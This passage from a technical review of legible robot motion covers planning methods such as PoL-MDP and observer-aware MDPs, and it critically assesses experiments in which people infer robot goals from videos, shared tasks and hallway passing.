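Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, removed the observer's changing beliefs from the problem. Their method, PoL-MDP, starts by solving an ordinary MDP for each possible goal. It then gives every action in every state a fixed legibility score:

score for goal *n* = exp(β × Q_n) / Σ over goals *m* of exp(β × Q_m)

Q_n is the action's value for a robot with goal *n*. If β = 5 and an action has a value of 0.8 for the true goal and 0.5 for the only other goal, it scores 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. These scores become the rewards in a new MDP, which standard methods can solve quickly because the rewards no longer depend on the past. A robot using PoL-MDP also plans ahead to reach states where it can be legible, whereas Persiani and Hellström's rule adjusts only the current action.

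The shortcut makes the observer model less realistic. The score compares an action's value across goals, so it depends on where the robot is as well as what it does. A robot that stands still beside the green goal gets a good score for green, because standing there has a higher value if the goal is green than if the goal is across the room. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula avoids this by counting only progress since the start.

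Faria and colleagues compared PoL-MDP with the legible MDP in simulated mazes where each move had a 15% chance of leaving the robot in place. They chose this kind of failure because a robot that veered off course might accidentally suggest another goal. One set of tests used a 625-cell maze with 3 to 10 goals, and the other varied the maze's size from 40 to 5,625 cells. There were 250 problems per maze, and each method had two hours to solve each problem.

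PoL-MDP solved all the problems in time. The legible MDP failed on 4% to 13% of the problems in mazes with up to 100 cells, and on roughly 40% to 60% in most of the larger mazes. As the number of goals grew, the two methods produced about equally legible behaviour, and each did slightly better on its own measure of legibility. This comparison covers only problems that both methods solved, and Faria and colleagues discarded the slowest solutions to even out the samples, so harder problems may be under-represented.

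Faria and colleagues also used PoL-MDP to teach a computer program through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers the reward behind examples of good actions. Examples from an optimal teacher can be ambiguous because the best action in a given state is often the same for several goals. In mazes with six possible goals, the learner saw what the teacher would do in up to 20 random, unconnected states. It identified the goal in about 80% of trials after five examples from a legible teacher, but needed seven from an optimal teacher to do as well. The difference disappeared after about 12 examples.

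When the examples formed a continuous path through the maze, the legible teacher had no significant advantage. Faria and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a continuous path leads the learner towards the right goal anyway. Legible examples may therefore be most useful for teaching what to do in isolated situations, such as at one difficult corner.

### Teams, partial views and changing goals

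Most of this research involves one robot and one observer. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) pair a legible leader with a follower. In their example, two people assemble a cabinet with drawers. If one first collects all the parts for the frame, the other can tell that their partner is building the frame and can start on the drawers.

In their simulation, two agents had to collect six pieces of food on grids of up to 20 by 20 cells. Only the leader knew the order, and neither agent could pick up anything alone. The follower used Bayesian inference to infer the leader's target. A legible leader kept away from food that it wasn't heading for, even if this made its path longer. Over 250 simulations per grid size, teams with a legible leader took the same number of steps as teams with an optimal leader, or fewer. A detour can therefore save the team time if it gets the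 follower moving sooner.

*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also uses legibility to improve collaboration. According to Faria and colleagues, its method assumes that every agent acts legibly, whereas a PoL-MDP leader can work with a partner that follows an optimal policy. *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues) uses inverse reinforcement learning because reward-maximising policies are sometimes hard for users and other agents to understand.

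*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the observer-aware MDP to an observer who sees only part of what happens. The robot knows what the observer can see, so it can choose a path that keeps it in view when its direction reveals its goal. The goal may also change along the way, as it would for a robot running errands around a building.

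Lepers and colleagues can also make the next action predictable when the observer doesn't know the goal. At each step, the observer bets on the action that seems most probable, and the robot's reward is minus the probability that the bet fails. If left and right are tied as the most probable actions and the robot turns left, the reward is −0.5. If the robot does something else, the reward is −1. This reward applies only to the next action, so it is closer to the everyday idea of readability than a score for complete plans is.

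### Comparing an action with its most confusable rival

*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a system for people with motor impairments, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick. The robot has no goal of its own, but estimates which object the person wants and helps to reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, ordinary help towards the tissue looks just like help towards the cup. The person can't tell whether the robot has identified the right object, and has to keep steering.

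The robot therefore uses its movement to convey which object it has inferred. In logarithms, the score introduced earlier is

log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

The probabilities come from a model of how a person with each goal would push the joystick. A posterior depends on all the rival goals, whereas this score depends only on the strongest one, so the two can favour different actions. Suppose there are ten possible goals. One action has a probability of 0.5 under the true goal, 0.5 under one rival and 0 under the other eight. Another has a probability of 0.5 under the true goal and 0.1 under each of the nine rivals. With equal priors, the first action gives the true goal a higher posterior (0.50 against 0.36), but it leaves one rival equally probable. After the second action, the true goal is five times as probable as any other, so that action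 is better for someone who has to make a single guess.

The robot also adjusts how much control it takes. The person's input normally has a weight of 0.6. This falls towards 0.2 as the arm gets closer to the inferred goal, but only if the robot is more than 60% confident. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* includes two tests with people. In the first, 20 participants steered a dot on a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets. The program stopped halfway, and the participants said whether they thought the robot had understood them and which target they thought it had inferred.

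| Weight on legibility | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the target that the robot had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for intuitive behaviour (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Rating for collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Without legibility, people did little better than chance at naming the target. The medium weight produced nearly all of the improvement. Some participants rated collaboration lower at the highest weight because the robot seemed too assertive, even though they found its movement very clear.

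In the second test, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% and raised the average rating for intuitive behaviour from 5.1 to 8.3, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The researchers didn't stop the arm to ask participants which box it had inferred, for safety and to avoid interrupting the task. The test therefore measured people's effort and impressions, but not whether they had read the robot correctly.

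Both tests had only two targets, and neither examined what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible movement could help the person notice the mistake early, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

### Which alternatives are on the list

A robot can be distinguishable only from the policies that someone has put on the list. Suppose the observer of the cleaning robot considers a third policy, which turns left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. With equal priors, the posteriors become

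P(own policy | left) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 0.38

P(own policy | right) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.29

The left turn is now both more valuable and more legible, so the robot would turn left whatever weight it gave to legibility. If the person considers the third policy but the robot's list omits it, the robot will turn right and make itself harder to understand.

Even adding a near-duplicate of the original rival to the list changes when the robot switches to the right turn. With equal priors for all three policies, it switches at a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.43, because the rival now counts twice, although the person's view of the robot hasn't changed. Equal priors therefore aren't neutral, because they depend on how finely the designer has divided up the alternatives.

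In a hallway, the designer also has to choose between listing destinations and listing passing sides, the two kinds of intent in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. If everyone in the hallway is heading for the same exit, a list of destinations has only one entry, so every movement counts as perfectly legible, even one that leaves the pedestrian unsure which way to step.

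### Policies that act alike

An observer can't tell two policies apart if they differ only in situations the robot doesn't encounter. Suppose one cleaning robot avoids wet floors and another ignores them, and they are otherwise the same. While the floor is dry, every action has the same probability under both policies, so watching doesn't change the observer's estimate of which policy the robot follows. Persiani and Hellström's rule can't help, because the penalty for confusing the two is the same for every action. A robot that plans further ahead could look for a puddle, but if the building has none, it would have to tell people its policy.

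The same problem arises when an observer tries to infer a robot's state. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) simulates an aircraft that has to stay near a target on the ground. A second program receives only the aircraft's steering commands and has to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target. If the aircraft flies in a perfect circle around the target, it banks at a constant angle, so the commands show that it is on the circle but not where on the circle it is.

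Enriquez Fernandez and Bird rewarded the aircraft both for staying near the target and for making the second program's estimates more accurate. The resulting policy gave more informative commands, with little effect on the original task. But the second program was given the aircraft's policy and dynamics in advance, and someone watching an unfamiliar robot knows neither.

### Distinctive but hard to understand

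An action can distinguish two policies even if it is very unlikely under both. If the cleaning robot's own policy would make it spin on the spot with probability 0.001 and the rival policy would do so with probability 0.00001, a single spin gives the true policy a posterior of 99%. A person who saw the spin would probably think the robot had broken down. The spin's low value makes the robot less likely to choose it, but the robot would spin anyway if the weight on legibility were high enough.

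Miura and Zilberstein found a milder case in their maze. A robot heading for goal A detoured south to show that it wasn't going to goal B. The detour also took it away from both goals, which made it look more like a robot moving at random. When they added random movement to the observer's list and penalised the robot for resembling it, the robot made a smaller detour. Planning researchers use the same remedy with their unknown model.

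The coloured tunnel shows another way to misunderstand distinctive behaviour. Persiani argues that someone who saw the agent avoid purple cells would conclude that purple earns the agent no reward. That is correct, but the person might also conclude that purple is harmful, since the agent also steers around obstacles. The simulated observer could not make this mistake, because its list of policies did not include avoiding purple.

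### Observers who share the robot's values

In both of Persiani and Hellström's simulations, the observer used the same Q-values as the robot, so the robot chose actions to raise a probability that the researchers then measured with the same formula. The simulations show that the rule works as intended, and how much it reduces reward and increases collisions. They can't show that a person would identify the policy, because a person may expect different actions from the same policy. The method allows the observer to have different Q-values from the robot, but Persiani and Hellström didn't test this.

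A mismatch between the robot's model of the person and the person's actual expectations can reverse the effect. At the junction, the robot calculates that turning right instead of left will raise the probability of its true policy from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the person expects the true policy to turn right with probability 0.1 and the rival to do so with probability 0.4. A left turn would then give the true policy a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, while a right turn would give it only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. By turning right, the robot would give up some of its reward and mislead the person, even though its own measure would improve.

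Only a test with people could reveal such an error. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein, 2021) reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better, and Faria and colleagues tested PoL-MDP with 150 people online. Persiani and Hellström had no human participants, so we don't know whether people could tell which colour the agent in the tunnel was after.

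## Experiments with people watching a robot

To check whether people interpret a robot's behaviour as the formulas predict, researchers usually show participants a video or diagram of a robot partway through a task and ask questions about its behaviour. Participants don't share a room with the robot or have to act on what they see, so researchers can recruit hundreds of people online and keep everything except the robot's behaviour the same.

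### Ways of asking

A common way to measure legibility is to ask participants to stop a video of the robot as soon as they think they know its goal, and then to name the goal. The result combines speed and correctness, so researchers have to decide how to count wrong guesses. Dragan and Srinivasa gave wrong guesses a score of zero and earlier correct guesses more points. Faria and colleagues recorded the stopping time for a correct guess and the full length of the video for a wrong one. With this method, if two people both stop a 20-second video after 4 seconds and only one is right, their average recorded time is 12 seconds rather than 4.

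Stopping times also depend on how sure people want to be before they answer. A cautious person may stop the video of a very legible movement later than a hasty person stops the video of an ambiguous one. Researchers can avoid this by cutting the video off at fixed points, as Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) did in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. The share of correct guesses then shows how much people can infer by each cutoff, but not between cutoffs.

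Researchers measure predictability with a different question, because the observer has to know the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa told participants which object the robot would reach for and asked them to draw the path they expected, so that they formed an expectation before seeing the video. Participants then watched the video and rated how well it matched that expectation, on a scale from 1 to 7. For explicability, researchers ask how surprising the behaviour is. Researchers in many studies also ask how confident people are in their answers, which measures how readable the robot seems to them, whether or not they have understood it.

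### Feeling sure and being right

Takayama and colleagues found a difference between the two when they tested Dooley's animations on 273 people. The clips showed the robot opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room, and asking for help plugging itself in. Some participants saw it show forethought before each action, and the others saw only the movements the task required. Participants described in their own words what the robot was trying to do and rated how sure they were.

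Forethought raised people's average rating of how well they could read the robot from 5.20 to 5.69 out of 7. But it did not significantly improve their descriptions (p = 0.37), which Takayama and colleagues counted as correct if they contained one of two verbs chosen for each task.

The scoring may have hidden a real gain. About 84% of the descriptions of the door clip contained "open" or "enter", but only 29% of those for the ushering clip contained "direct" or "greet". Someone who wrote that the robot was inviting a person in would have understood the scene and still scored zero. Another explanation, suggested by Takayama and colleagues, is that they had staged the scenes too clearly. If a robot stands in front of a door with little else in view, viewers can guess that it will do something with the door, so showing forethought adds little. They also recommended that future studies show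 each clip only once and measure how quickly people understand it.

Showing forethought also made the robot seem more appealing (4.83 against 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54). In a second set of clips, the robot either looked pleased or disappointed at the outcome of its task or moved on without reacting. Reacting raised its rating for competence and intelligence from 3.86 to 4.72, even though it performed the task no better. Succeeding at the task instead of failing raised the rating by about as much (3.86 to 4.74).

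Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2026. They asked 210 people to each watch ten short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and predict its next action. When the robot gave no signal, 14% of the predictions were correct, roughly what guessing among the six possible answers would achieve. When it leaned, crouched or gestured with its arm, accuracy rose to 44%, but average confidence fell slightly, from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7.

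Lights raised accuracy to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. The figures for speech and text are unsurprising, because a display that reads "TURNING LEFT" states the answer. Cohen and colleagues also enlarged the display in the videos, and acknowledge that online videos may overestimate how well such signals work in person. The comparison probably underestimates how well movement can communicate, because they hadn't optimised the robot's body movements for legibility. The robot also took the same path whatever it signalled, so the study can't show how much a more legible path would have helped.

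Together, these two studies are a good reason not to use confidence as a substitute for accuracy. Confidence still matters, because a person who correctly guesses that the robot will turn left may not step aside if they don't trust the guess.

### Testing legibility against predictability

Dragan and Srinivasa's theory predicts that, in an ambiguous scene, people will identify the goal sooner from the more legible movement but find the more predictable movement closer to what they expected. To test this, they recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

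Participants watched a dot on a screen, the two-armed robot HERB, or a human reach for one of two objects that stood close together. For each, Dragan and Srinivasa prepared one movement that scored higher for legibility and one that scored higher for predictability. They tried to keep anything else from giving the goal away. They kept HERB's elbow, fingers and timing the same in both movements, and cropped the human's head out of the picture so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes. They also slowed the videos down.

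Guessing at a random moment would have scored 2.5. People identified the goal better from the legible movements, scoring 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Other factors, such as how early each person was willing to commit to an answer, must have mattered far more.

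The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the human. When the human exaggerated the reach, viewers usually named the right object but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate. If so, a robot that moves very much like a person may have less room to exaggerate.

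The prediction about expected movement had less support. On average, people rated the predictable movements 0.8 points closer to their expectations, again a small effect. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the prediction held for the dot and the human, although the p-value printed for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant and is probably a misprint. The prediction failed for HERB, whose legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the supposedly predictable one.

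The participants' drawings show what went wrong. People mostly drew straight lines to the goal for the dot and the human. For HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew paths more like the legible one, which swung out to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa held the five interviews described earlier to find out why. Three of the five people expected HERB's hand to come in from the right, much as in the legible reach, either to avoid the other object or because they thought HERB wasn't flexible enough to reach straight for the goal.

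So the movement that was inefficient according to the theory was sensible for the robot these people had in mind. Their answers don't contradict the principle of rational action, since each person gave a practical reason for the path they expected. The mistake was to assume that everyone would judge HERB's efficiency by the same cost function as the dot's. Five interviews are too few to show how common each expectation is, but they explain how one movement could be more legible than another and no less predictable. The evidence that legibility and predictability conflict in practice therefore comes mainly from the dot.

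### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa ran another experiment to test their cap on cost. They made seven paths for the dot: the most predictable path, and the most legible paths they could generate with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, showed each a single path in a 28-second video, and asked them to stop the video when they knew the goal. After they removed incomplete responses and people who failed an attention check, 297 responses remained.

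The choice of path mattered much more in this experiment and explained about 20% of the variation in scores. All the paths with a cap of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at a cap of 40. Scores did not fall significantly at higher caps, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to. The data ruled out a fall of about 2.8 points or more, but not a smaller one.

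The stop button contributed to the problem. At the highest caps, most people stopped the video near the beginning, and others waited until almost the end. Those who stopped early had correctly inferred the goal when the dot veered away from the wrong one, but they never saw it keep going. Their scores therefore gave no information about the part of the path where the theory predicted confusion.

In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed the first half of the movement before asking for the goal. People were more often right, and more confident, with a cap of 40 than with either the predictable path or a cap of 320. (The printed p-value for the difference in confidence between caps of 40 and 320 is 0.45, but it doesn't fit the other statistics and looks like another misprint.) People also reported a much stronger belief that the dot was heading for neither goal at a cap of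 320 than at 40 (p < 0.001).

This result supports limiting exaggeration, and it confirms that real observers can reject both goals, a possibility the formula excludes. The best cap, 40, applies only to this dot, pair of goals and cost function, so a designer would have to repeat the test for another robot.

### Surprise and unlisted goals

Sreedharan and colleagues built the possibility of an unlisted goal into their Bayesian framework, and tested it with maps rather than videos of their office robot. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, but might also have other tasks. The maps included a plant and a rubbish bin, which the instructions never mentioned.

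One group saw the robot start on an expected route to the coffee, and 28 of 31 people correctly inferred its goal. Another group saw it take a long detour that ruled out the mail, and 27 of 30 people answered that it was after neither the mail nor the coffee.

Sreedharan and colleagues added the plant and the bin to make people less certain that they knew all the robot's possible goals. They placed one object in the direction of each path, so someone who saw the detour could easily have concluded that the robot was going to empty the bin. Such objects plausibly change the goal people infer, but the study can't show how much they contributed, and the detour might have been enough by itself. Sreedharan and colleagues describe no map without the extra objects, and both groups had read that there might be other tasks.

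Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the prediction that behaviour is more surprising when the robot has passed over more good alternatives. Participants compared two maps on which the robot's path was equally far from the expected one, but one map had more routes that were nearly as good as the best. They rated the path on that map as slightly more surprising, at 8.2 against 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.04). These averages exclude 12 participants and cover only the 22 who said they had expected a straight line. The exclusion is reasonable for testing what follows from a particular expectation, but a robot in a real office would also have to deal with people like those 12.

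In a third study, 32 people saw a route that suited both goals and 31 saw one that suited only the coffee. The framework predicts similarly low surprise in both cases, because at least one known goal explains each route. Average surprise was 2.2 and 1.9 out of 7, respectively, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.4). This is consistent with the prediction, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

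### Legible policies in a maze

Faria and colleagues used an online guessing game to test PoL-MDP, their method for finding legible policies with less computation. Each of 150 people watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas. One group saw the robot follow legible policies, and the other saw it follow optimal ones. About 88% of the participants had little or no experience with robots.

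| Measure | Optimal policy | Legible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 70% | 85% |
| Average time, with wrong guesses counted as the full video | 18.2 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.78 | 6.08 |

The legible policy reduced the share of wrong guesses from 30% to 15%. Unlike in the studies by Takayama and Cohen, confidence and accuracy improved together. The 2.5-second difference in time is harder to interpret. The group that made more mistakes was assigned more full-length times, so some of the difference must reflect accuracy rather than speed.

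The significance test for accuracy also appears to treat the roughly 1,500 guesses as independent, although each person made ten of them. This makes the result look more certain than it is, but the improvement is probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test.

This is better evidence for legible policies than any simulation, because the people guessing did not share the robot's formula. But it doesn't show that PoL-MDP's shortcut leaves legibility undiminished. Faria and colleagues compared the method with the slower legible MDP only in simulation, and nobody in the guessing game saw the legible MDP's behaviour. People also inferred a lot from the optimal policy, even though it isn't designed to be legible. They guessed quite well, whereas random guessing among the six areas would be right about 17% of the time.

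### Comparing formulas on the same movements

When researchers propose a new way to generate legible movement, they usually compare its best movement with one from an older method. Wallkötter and colleagues point out that comparing ten methods this way would take 45 experiments. Judging a method by a single movement is also risky, because the method that does better between one pair of points might do worse elsewhere on the table.

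They therefore designed a set of movements by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal of each one, and calculated how well ten formulas from six papers, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, predicted those guesses. They could test any number of other formulas on the same guesses without recruiting anyone else.

In the main experiment, 640 people watched videos of a real robot arm reaching for one of three coloured objects. The arm made eight different movements, including one that was meant to be confusing. About 80 people saw each movement, cut off after 25%, 50% and 75%, and then in full. Wallkötter and colleagues ranked the clips by each formula and by how often people guessed the object correctly. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

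Most of the correlations were around 0.5 in size. The formula from *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* had the highest, but it had an advantage because it uses people's guesses to compute its score. Among the formulas that need no human feedback, one by Bodden and colleagues did best overall. It compares the direction of the hand's movement with the direction of the goal. Wallkötter and colleagues didn't tune any of the formulas to the scene, and tuning could have improved the results.

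The formulas designed for reinforcement learning had negative correlations, so they tended to rank the clips in the wrong order. They penalise long movements, but a clip that shows more of a movement is both longer and easier to interpret. The problem comes partly from comparing clips from different stages, since it would not arise for a robot choosing between two complete movements.

Mixing the stages may also have made some of the other formulas look better than they are. People guess better as the hand approaches an object, and any formula that rewards closeness to the goal also gives a higher score. A formula could therefore reach a correlation of 0.5 even if it were poor at distinguishing a clear start from an ambiguous one, which is what a legible robot most needs to do.

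In a second experiment, 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three camera angles. The angle affected how well they guessed the goal, even though the movements were the same. Most of the formulas gave a movement the same score from every angle, because they use only its position in space. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula also gave the straight movement a higher legibility score than the other one, but people found it less legible. The experiment had only two movements, so this was a single wrong comparison.

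The formulas can still be useful, but a higher score doesn't prove that people will find a robot's behaviour clearer. For example, the dial setting that Shi and colleagues score highest might not be the one people find clearest, especially if they are standing to one side of the table.

### From videos to a real robot

Even an accurate measurement from a video may not apply to a robot in the room. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* used the same questions in both settings. A wheeled robot had to convey messages such as an error or an upcoming left turn. It used either lights alone or a small humanoid robot, mounted on top, that pointed, moved its head and usually spoke. The analysis included 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich who watched the robot itself.

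The online participants interpreted 65% of the messages correctly on average, and the museum visitors only 35%. Accuracy fell most for the lights. Across both settings, 77% of answers were correct when the humanoid announced the turn, compared with 33% for a moving yellow light based on a car's indicator. People apparently didn't apply the convention to a robot that looks nothing like a car.

The large fall from 65% to 35% may have had causes other than the robot's physical presence. Online participants could replay the videos, while the museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, from different positions. The two groups were also different people. However, the researchers had screened off the area to reduce distractions, so people might understand the robot even less well in a busy corridor. The study tested only signals, and movements towards a goal, such as an arm reaching for an object,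 might lose less of their legibility outside a video. Still, a robot that 85% of people understand on a screen may not be understood by as many in a building.

### Conditions that favour the robot

Experiments with people watching a robot are well suited to comparing movements. When researchers randomly assign which path each person sees and keep everything else the same, any difference in guesses must come from the path or from chance. These experiments can also expose a wrong assumption, as the one with HERB did. They are less reliable for estimating how often people would understand the robot in daily life, because the experimental conditions are unusually easy.

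Most participants receive a list of possible goals. Someone who knows that the arm is reaching for one of two objects can guess correctly half the time, and doesn't have to consider other goals, such as wiping the table. Adding "neither" as an answer helps, but it also reminds people of a possibility they might not have considered. Asking them to describe the goal in their own words avoids both problems, but someone then has to decide which descriptions count as correct.

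Slowed videos give people more time to think than a real movement would. Suppose a reach that normally takes 2 seconds lasts 28 seconds in a video. If people identify the goal 3 seconds earlier in the video, the same advantage at normal speed would be only about 0.2 seconds, which may be too short to use. Slowing the video is a sensible way to keep differences in reaction time from obscuring the result, but it makes it hard to tell how much time people would save with a real robot.

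The participants also give the robot their full attention, because finding its goal is their whole task and researchers discard the answers of people who fail an attention check. A person making tea beside the robot might look up only when the reach is half finished and miss the exaggerated start. Distraction can change the effect of legible movement, as the title of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* indicates.

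Finally, a wrong guess has almost no consequences for the participants. Faria and colleagues showed people a score at the end of the game, and the participants in *Legible Shared Autonomy* had to steer, but most people who watch a video can guess early without risk. At the table, a wrong guess means walking to the wrong shelf, so a person might wait another second to be sure. By then, a direct reach could have made the goal just as clear.

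## Experiments with people working or walking beside a robot

Someone who works with a robot has to act on what they infer. At the tea table, every glance at the arm takes time away from gathering ingredients. Researchers therefore measure behaviour, such as when people start, how long the job takes and how smoothly they walk. These measures don't always agree with each other, or with what people say afterwards.

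A person who acts alongside a robot can also change what the robot should do. If you step to the left in a hallway, the robot may need to change its path, whereas a viewer can't affect a robot in a video. Some experiments allow for this influence and others exclude it. In the tea experiment, for example, the robot followed a fixed sequence whatever the person did.

### Filling tea orders

Dragan and colleagues recruited 18 people, only five of whom had a technical background, to fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant gathered the matching ingredients. Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, but the back cups were closer together and farther from the robot,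 which made the third order the more demanding test.

Each participant did one round with predictable, one with legible and one with functional motion, in varying order. The functional motion came from a standard planner that samples positions at random until it finds a path without collisions. Dragan and colleagues generated several such paths and used the least legible one, so their results show how confusing functional motion can be rather than how confusing it usually is. All the movements took the same time.

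Coordination time was the time from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. In the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. In the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory predicts when there is little ambiguity.

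However, total task time, measured until the last ingredient reached the tray, was not significantly shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.27). Participants took slightly longer to gather the ingredients in the legible condition. Video recordings showed that some of them inferred the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which researchers can't observe in experiments that end when a participant stops a video.

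Despite the p-value, legible motion probably saved most participants some time, but less than the reduction in coordination time suggests. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, which would be unlikely if the kind of motion made no difference. The published analysis appears to treat the 54 test trials as if they came from 54 different people, which makes a small but consistent difference harder to detect.

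Participants complained about functional motion mainly because it was hard to coordinate with, not because they felt unsafe. Some leaned back, but people still gathered ingredients while the arm was moving, and one called "Wait for me!" as she tried to catch up. Several saw a purpose in the random path, thinking the robot was searching for a cup or had tricked them.

### Rating the helpful motion as the expected one

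After the task, participants rated how legible and how predictable each motion had been. They tended to rate the legible motion higher for both, although Dragan and colleagues had expected the predictable motion to score higher for predictability. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Some participants called the legible motion natural, direct or efficient. Others remembered the predictable motion as starting towards the wrong cup, which it hadn't done. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that people came to believe the motion that had helped them was the one they would have expected, even though the robot had moved predictably in the practice round.

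The correlation includes the ratings of functional motion, which people found both hard to interpret and surprising. Those low scores could produce a high correlation even if people distinguished well between legible and predictable motion. The predictability ratings are better evidence that they did not, because the predictable motion scored no higher than the legible motion.

Another possible explanation is that people had never expected this robot to take the supposedly predictable path, as in the earlier experiment with HERB. To check, Dragan and colleagues ran an online follow-up with 16 people who didn't have to coordinate with the robot. They saw a motion from the practice round and thought about how the robot would move in the test scene. They then watched both motions and chose the one that better matched their expectation. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time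 (p = 0.025).

This supports rationalisation, but the follow-up was small. The p-value fits 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice. Besides changing the need to coordinate, the follow-up had people watch videos and form an expectation beforehand. People in the main experiment may have rationalised partly because they were asked about their expectations only after they had seen the motion.

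A questionnaire that asks people to rate legibility and predictability separately may not measure two different things. After a shared task, both ratings may mostly reflect how easy the robot was to work with, so a robot that scores well on both may not have moved as people expected. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to draw or describe the movement they expect before they see it, and by measuring legibility by how long people take to act.

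The same problem affects *Legible Shared Autonomy*, in which people steered a robot arm that assisted them. Their ratings for intuitive behaviour and for collaboration correlated at 0.93, and the researchers conclude that feeling understood is the main driver of good collaboration. But the same people gave both ratings straight after each trial, and the analysis combined ordinary and legible assistance, which can inflate a correlation, as functional motion did in the tea experiment. The reduction in joystick effort is stronger evidence that legible assistance helped, because it doesn't depend on people's opinions.

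### Signalling a passing side or a destination

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis describe two experiments in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. In the first, 45 people walked back and forth to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end, as if they were inspecting a factory. A wheeled robot always drove in the opposite direction, so they had to pass it on every crossing. Each person did five trials of about 80 seconds, one with each of these strategies:

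- **Destination:** the robot made it clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** the robot signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- **Adaptive side:** the robot predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other one.
- **Social Momentum:** the robot reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from both parties' movements. This is an earlier method by Mavrogiannis and colleagues.
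- **No signal:** the robot only tried to reach its end of the hallway without a collision.

Goyal and colleagues used average acceleration to measure how abruptly people had to change their walking. Average acceleration was lower with all three passing-side strategies than with no signal, and highest when the robot signalled its destination. The table shows people's ratings on nine-point scales and two further measures. Clearance time runs from when the predicted gap between person and robot rose above 0.8 metres, and stayed above it, to their closest approach. The robot's share is the proportion of collision avoidance that came from the robot's changes of speed and direction.

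| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Clearance time (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Signalling the destination was no better than sending no signal, and in some respects worse. The straight path along the hallway already made the destination as clear as possible, but it led towards the person coming the other way. Participants complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". The fixed-side strategy made people's walking smoother than no signal did, but participants rated the robot as no more competent, and some said it didn't adapt to how they walked. Social Momentum and the adaptive-side strategy improved both walking and ratings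 of competence.

Participants also rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and these ratings did not differ significantly between strategies. This may be because participants already knew the robot's destination, which was always the other end of the hallway. They had to infer which side it would pass on, but the statement did not cover that.

Clearance time is also an indirect measure of inference. Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time as a sign that the person understood earlier which side the robot would pass on. But a robot that swerves early creates clearance whether or not the person understands the swerve. Social Momentum produced the widest and earliest swerves, so part of its advantage may have come from the robot moving out of the way. The researchers added both clearance time and the robot's share after their planned analysis.

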